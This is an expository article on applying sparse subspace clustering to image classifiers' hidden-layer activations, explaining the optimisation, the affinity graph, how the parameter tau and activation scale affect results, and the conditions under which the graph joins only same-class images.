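# Sparse subspace clustering of hidden-layer activations in image classifiers

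## Activations, subspaces and the question of class separation

Sparse subspace clustering (SSC) groups data points when each group lies on or near its own flat surface in a high-dimensional space. It writes each point as a combination of a few other points, links it to those points, and divides the resulting graph into groups. Since 2021 researchers have applied SSC to the hidden layers of image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". Each data point is then the set of numbers that one layer computes for an image, so the graph links images. Comparing the graphs of successive layers suggests where in the network the classes become separated.

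### From an image to an activation vector

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The numbers a layer outputs for an image, listed as a single vector, are that image's activation vector at that layer.

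Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a classifier small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is a 32-by-32-pixel image with three colour values per pixel. The first layer, which is convolutional, slides 32 small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses. A little later, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 patch of a grid. Near the end are fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every number from the previous layer.

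| Layer | Output | Length of activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 32 × 32 pixels, 3 colours | 3,072 |
| Two convolutional layers, 32 filters each | 32 × 32 grid, 32 responses per cell | 32,768 each |
| Max-pooling | 16 × 16 grid, 32 responses per cell | 8,192 |
| Two convolutional layers, 64 filters each | 16 × 16 grid, 64 responses per cell | 16,384 each |
| Max-pooling | 8 × 8 grid, 64 responses per cell | 4,096 |
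| Fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 |
| Fully connected | 512 neurons | 512 |
| Output | one number per class | 10 |

(The lengths for the convolutional layers assume that a convolution keeps the width and height of its grid, which fits the 4,096 neurons further down.)

A photograph of a truck is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space at the input, in a 32,768-dimensional space one layer later, and in a 512-dimensional space just before the output. A thousand photographs form a cloud of a thousand points in each space. Class separation is the degree to which points of different classes occupy different parts of the cloud.

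### Mixed at one end, separable at the other

The input coordinates are pixel values, and no single pixel is strongly related to the class. Moving a truck a few pixels to the left changes thousands of coordinates without changing the class. Images of an airplane and a bird against a blue sky have similar values at most coordinates. The classes therefore usually overlap heavily.

Training pushes the classes apart at the output. The last layer computes ten weighted sums and turns them into ten positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. The training penalty for an image is the negative logarithm of the number for its correct class, which grows without limit as that number approaches zero. The network predicts the class with the largest number. Because each sum is linear in the last hidden layer's activation vector, the border between any two predicted classes is flat in that layer's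 space. If a network classifies nearly every image correctly, flat borders in that space must already separate nearly all the activation vectors of different classes.

Between the input and the output, the classes could separate a little at every layer or mostly within two or three layers. They could end up as tight clumps or as something more spread out. Accuracy at the output is compatible with all of these possibilities.

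Rauber and colleagues offer some early evidence that classes are better separated after training and in deeper layers. They projected the activation vectors of 2,000 test images into two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together, and counted how many of each point's six nearest neighbours in this projection shared its class. For photographs of house numbers and a network with four fully connected hidden layers, the average share in the last hidden layer was 20.94% before training. After training, it was 52.78% in the first hidden layer and 67% in the last.

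In their experiment on handwritten digits, however, the raw pixels alone scored 89.12%, and the last hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights scored 83.78%. Training raised that layer's score to 98.36%. Separation found at a hidden layer may therefore already have been present in the images, at least for easy data. All these scores describe flat t-SNE projections, which can distort the original space. *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure* (2026) derives conditions under which a network keeps the cluster structure of its original data.

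### Balls, planes and unions of subspaces

Whether classes count as separated depends on the shape a class is expected to have. The simplest shape is a compact ball, in which every member is a slightly altered copy of one typical member. Clustering by distance works well for this shape. The standard algorithm, k-means, picks a centre for each cluster, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps.

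Other classes spread out along flat directions, which linear subspaces can describe. A linear combination of vectors is the sum of those vectors after each is multiplied by a number. A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains the origin and every linear combination of its members. For example, all multiples of (1, 2) form a line through the origin of the plane. The dimension of a subspace is the number of independent directions needed to reach every point in it, which is one for a line and two for a plane. A union of subspaces is the set of points that lie on at least one of them, such as the floor and one wall of a room, both extended without end, with the origin on the line where they meet.

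Suppose one class lies on the floor, where the third coordinate is zero, and another on the wall, where the first coordinate is zero. The floor point a = (1, 5, 0) is about 1.4 away from the wall point b = (0, 5, 1) and 8 away from each of the floor points p = (9, 5, 0) and q = (−7, 5, 0), so grouping by distance would put a with b. But a is exactly half of p plus half of q. A combination that includes b needs at least three points, because it also requires a second wall point to cancel b's third coordinate and a floor point to supply the first. Preferring combinations of few points therefore groups a with its own class here, even though p and q are farther away.

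K-means also fails in this example if both classes spread evenly around the origin, because they then have the same centre. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) say that clustering data in subspaces needs separate methods because points in a subspace often don't gather around a centroid, and a point near the intersection of two subspaces can have nearest neighbours from both.

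Sparse subspace clustering (SSC) relies on a property called self-expressiveness: each point in a union of subspaces is a linear combination of other points in the data, provided each subspace contains enough points. There are usually infinitely many such combinations, and SSC looks for a sparse one, with few nonzero coefficients.

SSC can also work when activations form compact balls. A small ball far from the origin lies close to a line through the origin, so SSC can treat it as a one-dimensional subspace. It cannot separate two balls that lie in the same direction at different distances, which k-means would split easily. A layer could in principle separate its classes by direction, which SSC uses, or by position, which k-means uses.

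There is a physical reason to expect images of faces to form subspaces. Doubling the light doubles every pixel value, which moves the image along a line through the origin, and light from several lamps adds up. *LoomSC* (2026), a paper on faster subspace clustering, states the standard conditions: images of one person's face fit a low-dimensional subspace if the pose is fixed and the skin reflects light like a matte surface. The case is weaker for activation vectors. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite a conjecture that natural images lie on a curved surface in pixel space and that a network flattens this surface into a subspace. Ideally, there would be one subspace per class. The method assumes this, but a given layer may satisfy the assumption well, roughly or hardly at all.

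### Graphs and their eigenvectors

A weighted graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes and has a number for its strength. For example, the nodes could be four images, cats A and B and trucks C and D, with one edge of weight 1 joining the cats and another joining the trucks. A connected component consists of a node and every node reachable from it along edges, so this graph has two, {A, B} and {C, D}. In the ideal case that Elhamifar and Vidal describe, the graph SSC builds has exactly one component for each subspace.

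The same graph is also a table of numbers, or matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Multiplying W by (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 0, 0), so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 0, 1, 1) is another. The nonzero entries mark the cats in one vector and the trucks in the other.

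Real graphs have stray edges. If a weak edge, of weight 0.1, joins cat B to truck C, the graph has a single component, so counting components no longer finds the two classes. The eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue still separates them, since it is roughly (1, 0.95, −0.95, −1), with positive entries for cats and negative entries for trucks. Spectral clustering, the last stage of SSC, relies on this tolerance of weak stray edges. It uses the entries of several eigenvectors of the graph's matrix as coordinates for the nodes and runs k-means on those coordinates, where the groups have ideally become compact.

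### The images and the networks

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but divides them among 100 classes of 600, so the distinctions between classes are finer. It also groups the classes into 20 superclasses, such as aquatic mammals (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale).

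The networks come mainly from three families. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It is a plain stack of convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters, in versions with 11 to 19 trainable layers. ResNet, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), adds the input of each short block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction. In DenseNet, from *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, concatenated rather than summed.

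These designs affect how to interpret comparisons between layers. In VGG, later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer discards. In ResNet and DenseNet, shortcuts carry earlier activations forward, so two layers' activations may be similar partly because one includes the other's output.

### From moving objects to hidden layers

SSC began in computer vision. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Elhamifar and Vidal (2009) used it to separate moving objects in 167 video sequences, where the tracked points of one rigid object trace paths that share a low-dimensional subspace. Their longer 2012 paper, published in a journal in 2013, also used it to sort face photographs by person. In 2020, Saini and Papalexakis collected the activation vectors of a classifier's layers into matrices but analysed them with a different technique. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) applied SSC to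 such activations in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*. They built a graph for each of many layers and reported that images link more to their own class as depth increases. In *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations*, Saini, Shiao and colleagues (2025) used a low-rank version, which limits the number of independent columns in the coefficient matrix, whereas SSC limits the number of nonzero entries.

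### The steps in order

Applied to a trained network, the 2021 method and the analyses built on it run as follows.

1. Pass N images through the network and record the activation vector of each at one chosen layer. With d neurons in the layer, the vectors form a matrix X with d rows and N columns, one column per image.
2. Write each column of X as a combination of a few other columns, accepting a small reconstruction error. No image may use itself. The coefficients fill an N-by-N coefficient matrix C.
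3. Build the affinity graph W = |C| + |C|ᵀ, where the bars make every coefficient positive and the ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Two images share an edge if either one uses the other.
4. Compute eigenvectors of the graph's matrix. Two of them give each image a position in a flat picture.
5. Bring in the class labels, which steps 1 to 4 do not use (the network's own training did), and score how much of the edge weight falls within classes.
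6. Repeat for other layers with the same N images. The layers may differ in width, but every graph is an N-by-N table over the same images, so a similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare any two of them directly.

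## Building the affinity graph from a layer's activations

For d neurons and N images, the activation matrix X is d × N, and its column xᵢ is the activation vector of image i. Column cᵢ of the coefficient matrix C contains the weights used to reconstruct xᵢ, where entry cⱼᵢ is the weight on xⱼ. The reconstruction is Xcᵢ, so the equations xᵢ = Xcᵢ for all N images can be written together as X = XC.

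That equation has a useless solution, in which each image is written as one times itself. SSC excludes it by fixing every diagonal entry of C at zero.

### The sparsest combination

For image i, the exact problem is

$$\min_{c_i} \|c_i\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = Xc_i,\; c_{ii} = 0,$$

where ‖cᵢ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in cᵢ. A point in an r-dimensional subspace is a combination of r other points in general position there, so ideally, as Elhamifar and Vidal note, the count equals the dimension of the subspace.

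Trying every combination is impractical, because with 10,000 images there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick five neighbours for one of them. A much faster exact method is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that solved every case in polynomial time could also be used to solve many well-known problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method. To see why it is NP-hard, suppose xᵢ consists of 3m ones, and every other vector has exactly three ones and zeros elsewhere. Then m vectors can cover all 3m coordinates only if their ones never overlap. Deciding whether m vectors are enough therefore means deciding whether m of the triples split the coordinates exactly, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

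Elhamifar and Vidal replace the count with the sum of absolute values, the ℓ₁ norm:

$$\min_{c_i} \|c_i\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = Xc_i,\; c_{ii} = 0.$$

This problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is optimal. It also still tends to produce coefficients of zero. When an exact reconstruction exists, some optimal one has at most d nonzero coefficients, however many images there are. In such a solution for a layer of 512 neurons and 10,000 images, at least 9,487 of the 9,999 possible neighbours have a coefficient of zero. Minimizing the sum of squares would instead spread small coefficients over nearly all of them.

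The ℓ₁ solution can differ from the sparsest combination because the ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients depends on the lengths of the activation vectors. Suppose the target is (1, 1) and the available neighbours are (0.1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sparsest combination is ten times the first neighbour, which has an ℓ₁ norm of 10. Adding the other two neighbours gives an ℓ₁ norm of only 2, so the ℓ₁ solution leaves out the only neighbour that points in the same direction as the target. If all the vectors are first rescaled to length 1, the ℓ₁ solution uses that neighbour alone.

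### Accepting some error

Requiring exact reconstruction works for few real layers. The small classifier described earlier has convolutional layers with 32,768 outputs. Ten thousand activation vectors in such a space will usually be linearly independent, so none is an exact linear combination of the others. In the classifier's 512-neuron layer, however, almost any 512 activation vectors can reproduce any other exactly, whether or not the classes form subspaces.

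The version that Saini and colleagues used in 2021 therefore trades sparsity against error:

$$\min_{C} \; \|C\|_1 + \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|X - XC\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{diag}(C) = 0.$$

Here ‖C‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, and the second term is the sum of the squared errors over all neurons and images. The parameter τ (tau) sets the relative weight of the two terms. Both terms are sums over columns, so the problem splits into N separate problems, one per image.

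Elhamifar and Vidal also describe a variant for flat sets that don't pass through the origin, in which each image's coefficients must add up to 1. They give the example of the lines x = −1 and x = 1 in the plane. The smallest linear subspace containing either line is the whole plane, so the linear version cannot separate them. The 2021 objective doesn't require the coefficients to add up to 1. It is designed for classes that form subspaces through the origin, although nothing in a classifier's training requires a hidden layer's activations to have that structure.

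### The ADMM loop

Each term of the objective is easy to minimize alone. The error term is a least-squares problem, which can be solved with linear equations, and the absolute values can be handled one entry at a time. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) therefore gives each term its own copy of the coefficients, Z for the error and C for the sparsity, and makes the copies converge. A penalty of μ/2 times their squared difference helps them converge. sparse-plex's *ADMM for Computing Subspace Preserving Representations* explains that this penalty does not change the solution, because it is zero once the copies agree. A matrix of multipliers, Λ, accumulates the difference between the copies from pass to pass.

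In the 2021 algorithm C and Λ start at zero, and each pass goes as follows.

1. Solve for Z, with C and Λ held fixed:

$$Z \leftarrow (\tau X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1}(\tau X^\top X + \mu C - \Lambda)$$

This resembles ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero. Here the pull is towards the current C, corrected by Λ.

2. Compute Z + Λ/μ and move every entry towards zero by 1/μ. Entries smaller than 1/μ become exactly zero. The result is the new C.
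3. Set the diagonal of C to zero.
4. Add μ(Z − C) to Λ.

Two images with the same activation vector of length 1 illustrate the loop, with τ and μ both set to 10. The first solve gives each image a coefficient of 1/3 on itself and 1/3 on the other. Shrinkage subtracts 0.1 from both, and step 3 deletes the self-coefficient, which leaves 0.23 on the other image. Over the next passes that coefficient rises to 0.53, 0.76, 0.88 and 0.93, then settles back to 0.9. It stays below 1 because the last tenth would add more to the ℓ₁ term than it would subtract from the error term.

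Saini and colleagues set both τ and μ to 10, let μ adapt during the run, and recommend values between 10 and 100 for each. μ affects how fast the loop converges, while τ affects the solution itself. Elhamifar and Vidal, who use the same kind of loop, stop when the two copies differ by no more than a small tolerance in any entry, and report that 10⁻⁴ works well. They also found that ADMM gave better clusters than general-purpose interior-point solvers. Those solvers tend to return many tiny nonzero coefficients where ADMM returns zeros, and each one would add a stray edge to the graph.

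### From coefficients to edges

C is rarely symmetric, since image j's activations can help reconstruct image i's without the reverse being true. The affinity graph W = |C| + |C|ᵀ connects the two images if either coefficient is nonzero. Elhamifar and Vidal considered forcing C to be symmetric during the optimization, but that made the problem more complex and worked no better in practice.

Seven images in a layer of four neurons show what the edges mean. Using the exact ℓ₁ problem and leaving the activations at their original lengths, each image has one cheapest combination:

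| Image | Activation vector | Cheapest exact combination |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.414 · A3 − A2 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.414 · A3 − A1 |
| A3 | (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) | 0.707 · A1 + 0.707 · A2 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 · B2 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 · B1 |
| C1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | C2 |
| C2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | C1 |

The letters are the class labels, which played no part in the calculation. Adding the absolute coefficients in both directions gives, with the images in the same order,

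$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 2.121 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 2.121 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2.121 & 2.121 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2.5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight of 2.121 between A1 and A3, for instance, is the size of A3's coefficient in the expression for A1 (1.414) plus the size of A1's coefficient in the expression for A3 (0.707). The graph has three components, one per class, which is the ideal outcome. Whether this happens on real data depends on the angles between the subspaces and the spread of points within them.

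No neuron responds to both A1 and A2, so their cosine similarity is zero and a graph built from cosines would leave them unconnected. In W they share an edge of weight 2, because A3 contains a part of each, and rebuilding A1 from A3 requires subtracting A2. An edge in W therefore means that two images take part in the same linear relation, not necessarily that they resemble each other.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign of each coefficient, so A2's coefficient of −1 in the linear combination for A1 contributes the same amount to W as +1 would. In a layer without a ReLU, two images could have exactly opposite activation vectors, and W would connect them as strongly as the identical pair C1 and C2.

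The edge between B1 and B2 is the heaviest. B1 and B2 point in the same direction as each other, as do C1 and C2, so the extra weight comes only from their lengths. If one vector is r times as long as the other, the edge between them weighs r + 1/r, which is smallest when the lengths are equal and reaches 10.1 at r = 10. To reduce this effect, Elhamifar and Vidal optionally divide each column of the matrix C by its largest absolute entry before building W. In the example, this gives every edge a weight of 2 except A1–A2, which drops to 1.414. In their experiments on moving objects, it lowered the average clustering error from 2.79% to 2.18%. The 2021 method builds W directly from the output of ADMM, without this step.

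### What tau controls

Start with all of image i's coefficients at zero and consider a small coefficient ε on image j. It adds |ε| to the ℓ₁ term. To first order, it lowers the error term by at most τ|ε| times the absolute inner product of xᵢ and xⱼ. The trade pays only if τ|xᵢ · xⱼ| is greater than 1. An image therefore gets no coefficients at all when

$$\tau \max_{j \neq i} |x_i^\top x_j| \le 1.$$

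Other images can still use it in their own representations, which gives it edges. They do so when its inner product with the part of their vector that their other neighbours leave unexplained exceeds the threshold, which can happen even if its inner product with the full vector does not. For instance, A1 uses A2, which is orthogonal to it, to correct for its use of A3. When τ is very large, the problem approaches the exact one wherever the exact one has a solution. For values in between, no other image may have an inner product above 1/τ, in absolute value, with the unexplained remainder of xᵢ.

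In the seven-image example, lowering τ removes edges in a definite order:

| τ | A1–A2 | A1–A3 and A2–A3 | B1–B2 | C1–C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact problem | 2 | 2.12 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edge between the orthogonal images disappears first, at τ = 3.41. Class B stays connected longest only because its activation vectors are longer. At τ = 1, C1 and C2 are unconnected even though they are identical images.

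None of these values of τ produces a wrong edge, because the classes in the example share no neurons. Real classes do share neurons, so τ also affects how much weight goes to edges between classes. Suppose an image has the activation vector (1, 0.2), and its only possible neighbours are (1, 0) from its own class and (0, 1) from another. Its coefficients on them are 1 − 1/τ and 0.2 − 1/τ, with negative values set to zero. Raising τ alone shifts weight to the other class, which gets none at τ = 5, 10% at τ = 10 and nearly 17% at τ = 1,000.

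### Layers with different scales

Multiply every activation in a layer by s. The error X − XC grows by a factor of s and its square by s², so the objective becomes

$$\|C\|_1 + \frac{\tau s^2}{2}\,\|X - XC\|_F^2.$$

This is the objective for the original activations with τs² in place of τ. Halving the activations at τ = 10 gives the same graph as using the original activations at τ = 2.5. Lengthening the activations by a factor of only about 3.2 has the same effect as raising τ from 10 to 100, the whole recommended range.

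Layers can easily differ by more than that, if only because they differ in width. A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared entries, so if neurons have the same average squared activation in both layers, activation vectors in the small classifier's 32,768-output layer have 64 times the squared length of those in its 512-neuron layer. A τ of 10 in the narrow layer then corresponds to 640 in the wide one. In the example of the overlapping classes, that shift would raise the share of cross-class weight without changing the angles between activation vectors. Wide layers tend to come early in such networks, so the effect could make classes look more mixed in early layers and more separated in later ones, the same direction as the trend Saini and colleagues report.

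Activation vectors also vary in length between images within a layer. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied ResNets that were large relative to their training data. In long runs of consecutive layers, a small group of images produced activation vectors far longer than the median. Those images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background, and retraining the same architecture from a different random initialization could shift the effect to images with white backgrounds. In one such network, an image filled entirely with the right shade of blue produced even larger activations than the photograph it came from. Smaller networks trained on the same data had no such group.

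Long vectors incur little penalty as neighbours in an SSC graph, because even a small coefficient on one contributes a lot to a reconstruction. Reconstructing a long vector from short ones takes large coefficients, which produce heavy edges. Without rescaling, a few images with long activation vectors, such as those with blue skies, could have a disproportionate influence on W.

Elhamifar and Vidal choose τ from the data. For each image, find its largest absolute inner product with any other image, and let m be the smallest of these N numbers. Then set

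$$\tau = \frac{\alpha}{m}, \quad \alpha > 1.$$

Every image now passes the threshold, so none is left isolated. The rule also cancels the scale of the layer, because multiplying the activations by s multiplies m by s² and divides τ by s². They used α = 800 for the moving objects, and the clustering error stayed below 2.5% over a large range of α. In the seven-image example, m is 0.707, so their rule with α = 800 would set τ to 1,131. A fixed τ of 10 corresponds to an α of only about 7.

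That gap does not prove that 10 is too low. The tracked points of a rigid object lie almost perfectly on a subspace of at most four dimensions, so requiring close reconstruction does little harm. Activation vectors are unlikely to fit a subspace so closely, and a looser fit may well filter out some cross-class links. The rule is also sensitive to outliers because m depends on the single most isolated image in the set, so one activation vector close to zero can greatly increase τ for all the other images.

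The 2021 experiments use the same τ throughout, and the paper describes no rescaling of activations by layer or by image. The code is public, in a Python repository under the GitHub account 23Uday, so readers can check whether the implementation rescales them. If it does not, the effective tolerance for error differs between layers, and a difference between two layers' graphs reflects both the geometry and the scale of their activations. The same problem arises when comparing one layer at different stages of training, since training can change activation lengths.

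The reported trend may still be correct, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing the activation lengths or repeating the analysis at equal scale. The simplest way to equalize scale is to divide every activation vector by its length. Elhamifar and Vidal point out that rescaling points does not change which linear subspace they belong to. With unit vectors, τ = 10 has the same meaning in every layer: an image gets no coefficients of its own if no other image has a cosine with it above 0.1 in absolute value. However, normalizing removes any class information carried by length. In their 2025 work with low-rank self-expression, Saini and colleagues set the cutoff separately for each layer, keeping enough components to explain 80% of the variance. The layer's overall scale does not affect that choice.

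### The cost of 10,000 images

One of the 2021 experiments used the activations of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. C then has 100 million entries and takes up 0.8 gigabytes in double precision. ADMM has to keep at least four matrices of that size in memory at once. Step 1 of each pass multiplies two of them, which takes about 10¹² multiplications by the ordinary method. A hundred passes for a single layer therefore take 10¹⁴ multiplications, or a couple of minutes at 10¹² per second. With the 50,000 training images, the time increases 125-fold and each matrix takes up 20 gigabytes.

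Measured running times grow just as steeply. In Elhamifar and Vidal's face experiments, the average time rose 89-fold, from 1.8 to 160 seconds, when the number of photographs rose fivefold, from 128 to 640. When a layer has far fewer neurons (d) than there are images (N), a standard matrix identity can replace the N-by-N inverse in step 1 with a d-by-d one. With 512 neurons, this cuts the computation per pass roughly tenfold but doesn't reduce the memory needed for C.

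Using 1,000 images instead of 10,000 cuts the number of multiplications a thousandfold, but leaves only 100 images per class in CIFAR-10. If a class spans more than about 100 dimensions at some layer, its other images cannot reconstruct a given image well, and the method will also use images from other classes.

*Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2015) describes a different algorithm that can keep all the images. It builds each combination greedily. The residual, the part of xᵢ still unexplained, starts as xᵢ. At each step, the algorithm adds the image with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, refits all the coefficients so far by least squares, and computes the new residual. It stops after k images, or when the residual is short enough.

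For A1 in the seven-image example, orthogonal matching pursuit picks A3 first, with a coefficient of 0.707. The residual is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), so it picks A2 next, and refitting gives 1.414 · A3 − A2, the same combination as before. With k = 1, it would have stopped before picking A2, which is orthogonal to A1.

With k = 10, the algorithm stores at most 100,000 coefficients for 10,000 images instead of 100 million. In a 512-neuron layer, finding the neighbours takes about 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications over ten steps, half as many as one ADMM pass. Chong You and colleagues handled up to 100,000 points this way. The algorithm also doesn't require choosing τ. Stopping at k images makes the result independent of a layer's overall scale, which would remove one obstacle to comparing layers. Differences in length between activation vectors still matter, because long vectors have large inner products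 and the theory behind the algorithm assumes unit vectors. A fixed k also limits every image to the same maximum number of neighbours, whatever the dimension of its class.

The elastic net keeps the optimization but adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. Suppose an image has two exact duplicates. The ℓ₁ norm is the same whether one duplicate gets a coefficient of 1 or each gets one half, so the solver may leave one out. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and one half in the second, so the elastic net links the image to both. This gives a better-connected graph with more edges, but raising the squared penalty too far brings in neighbours from other classes. The algorithm saves computation by solving for a small set of candidate neighbours at a time, which leaves most coefficients out of the calculation. It then takes the inner product of the residual with every other image, and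 only images with a large enough value join the set for the next round.

Recent methods avoid storing the full coefficient matrix C. In *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025), a neural network generates the coefficients, so the number of unknowns no longer grows with the square of the number of images, and the trained network also works for new images. *LoomSC* writes C as the product of a smaller matrix and its transpose. Both methods learn the features and the coefficients together, which pushes the features towards a union of subspaces. This helps clustering, but an analysis of a trained classifier has to hold the activations fixed, or it would create the structure it is meant to detect. Such an analysis could therefore borrow only the compact form of C.

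## When the graph joins only images of the same class

Saini and colleagues took their 2021 results as a hint that a network moves its classes into disjoint subspaces, which meet only at the origin. Several theorems assume that each class lies in a subspace and state when SSC will then produce a clean graph, one whose edges join only images of the same class. The converse does not hold, because classes of a quite different shape can also produce a clean graph.

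### Independent subspaces

Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. For example, the three edges that meet at the corner of a room lie along independent lines because those lines span three dimensions, whereas three lines in one plane are not independent because they span only two.

Elhamifar and Vidal proved that when the subspaces are independent, solving the exact ℓ₁ problem always gives a graph that joins only images of the same class, however small the angles between the subspaces and however unevenly the images lie within them. The only requirement is that the images of each class still span its subspace when any one of them is left out.

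Suppose a combination that reconstructs a cat image uses both cats and images of other classes. Subtracting the cat part from the image leaves a remainder in the cat subspace. This remainder equals the non-cat part, so it also lies in the span of the other classes. If the class subspaces are independent, the cat subspace and that span share only the zero vector, so the non-cat part adds up to zero. Dropping it keeps the reconstruction exact and lowers the ℓ₁ norm, so the optimal combination contains only cats.

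If the class subspaces are independent, their dimensions can add up to no more than the number of neurons in the layer. In a layer of 512 neurons, ten classes can therefore average at most about 51 dimensions each, and the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 only about five.

### Disjoint subspaces

Subspaces are disjoint if each pair meets only at the origin, so three lines in one plane are disjoint. SSC can fail on disjoint subspaces. Suppose one class lies on the floor of the earlier example, where the third coordinate is zero, and two more classes lie on the lines through (0, 0.707, 0.707) and (0, 0.707, −0.707). One image from each line, each with a coefficient of 0.707, reconstructs the floor image (0, 1, 0). The coefficients' ℓ₁ norm is 1.41.

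Whether the floor class can reconstruct the image with a smaller coefficient total depends on where its other images are. If the two most useful ones are (0.985, 0.174, 0) and (−0.985, 0.174, 0), both 10° from the first axis, each needs a coefficient of 2.88. The total is then 5.76, and SSC links the image to the two wrong classes. If they are (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (−0.5, 0.866, 0), the total is 1.15 and SSC links the image to the right class.

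Elhamifar and Vidal proved a general form of this comparison. SSC uses only classmates for every point in a class's subspace if and only if the class's own images can reproduce each nonzero vector shared by that subspace and the span of all the other classes with a lower ℓ₁ norm of coefficients than the other images can.

The comparison can be described geometrically. The smallest convex solid containing a class's images and their negatives is a polytope, a flat-faced solid, centred on the origin. The lowest ℓ₁ norm at which those images can reproduce a vector is the factor by which the polytope must be scaled to reach that vector. The images of all the other classes form a second polytope in the same way. The graph joins only images of the same class if the class's own polytope reaches every vector that both can reach at a smaller factor than the second polytope does. This condition can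 fail if the other subspaces lie at a small angle to the class's own, or if the class's images bunch along a few directions and make its polytope thin.

A sufficient condition combines these two causes. The smallest principal angle between two subspaces, θᵢⱼ, is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. For images scaled to length 1 and a class of dimension rᵢ, the condition is

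$$\max_{\tilde{X}_i} \sigma_{\min}(\tilde{X}_i) > \sqrt{r_i}\, \max_{j \neq i} \cos\theta_{ij},$$

where X̃ᵢ is any set of rᵢ linearly independent images from the class. The smallest singular value σ_min is 1 if those images are orthogonal and approaches 0 as they become linearly dependent. Well-spread images therefore tolerate smaller angles.

Elhamifar and Vidal tested the trade-off on three random four-dimensional subspaces in a 50-dimensional space. Each subspace lay in the span of the other two, so the wrong subspaces could always reconstruct a point. The smallest principal angle ranged from 6 to 60 degrees and the number of points per subspace from 5 to 128, with 100 trials for each setting. They measured how much of each point's ℓ₁ norm fell on the wrong subspaces, and how many points spectral clustering put in the wrong group. Both errors were large when either the angle or the number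 of points was small, and both reached zero when the angle and the number of points were large enough. At small angles, adding points slightly reduced the share of the norm on the wrong subspaces but increased the clustering error, because the graph gained wrong edges.

None of these settings satisfies the sufficient condition. The smallest singular value of four unit vectors is at most 1, so four-dimensional subspaces would need angles above 60 degrees to satisfy it. The moving objects in Elhamifar and Vidal's videos, which span up to four dimensions, had principal angles below 10 degrees, yet SSC misplaced only about 2% of the points. A layer that violates the condition may still have a graph that joins only images of the same class.

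### Where the images are

Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, derived a less restrictive condition from the positions of the images. The condition is an inequality, and one side of it is the inradius, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a class's polytope when the image being reconstructed is left out. For r orthogonal images of length 1, the inradius is 1/√r, or 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.1 in a hundred. Adding images in new directions increases it.

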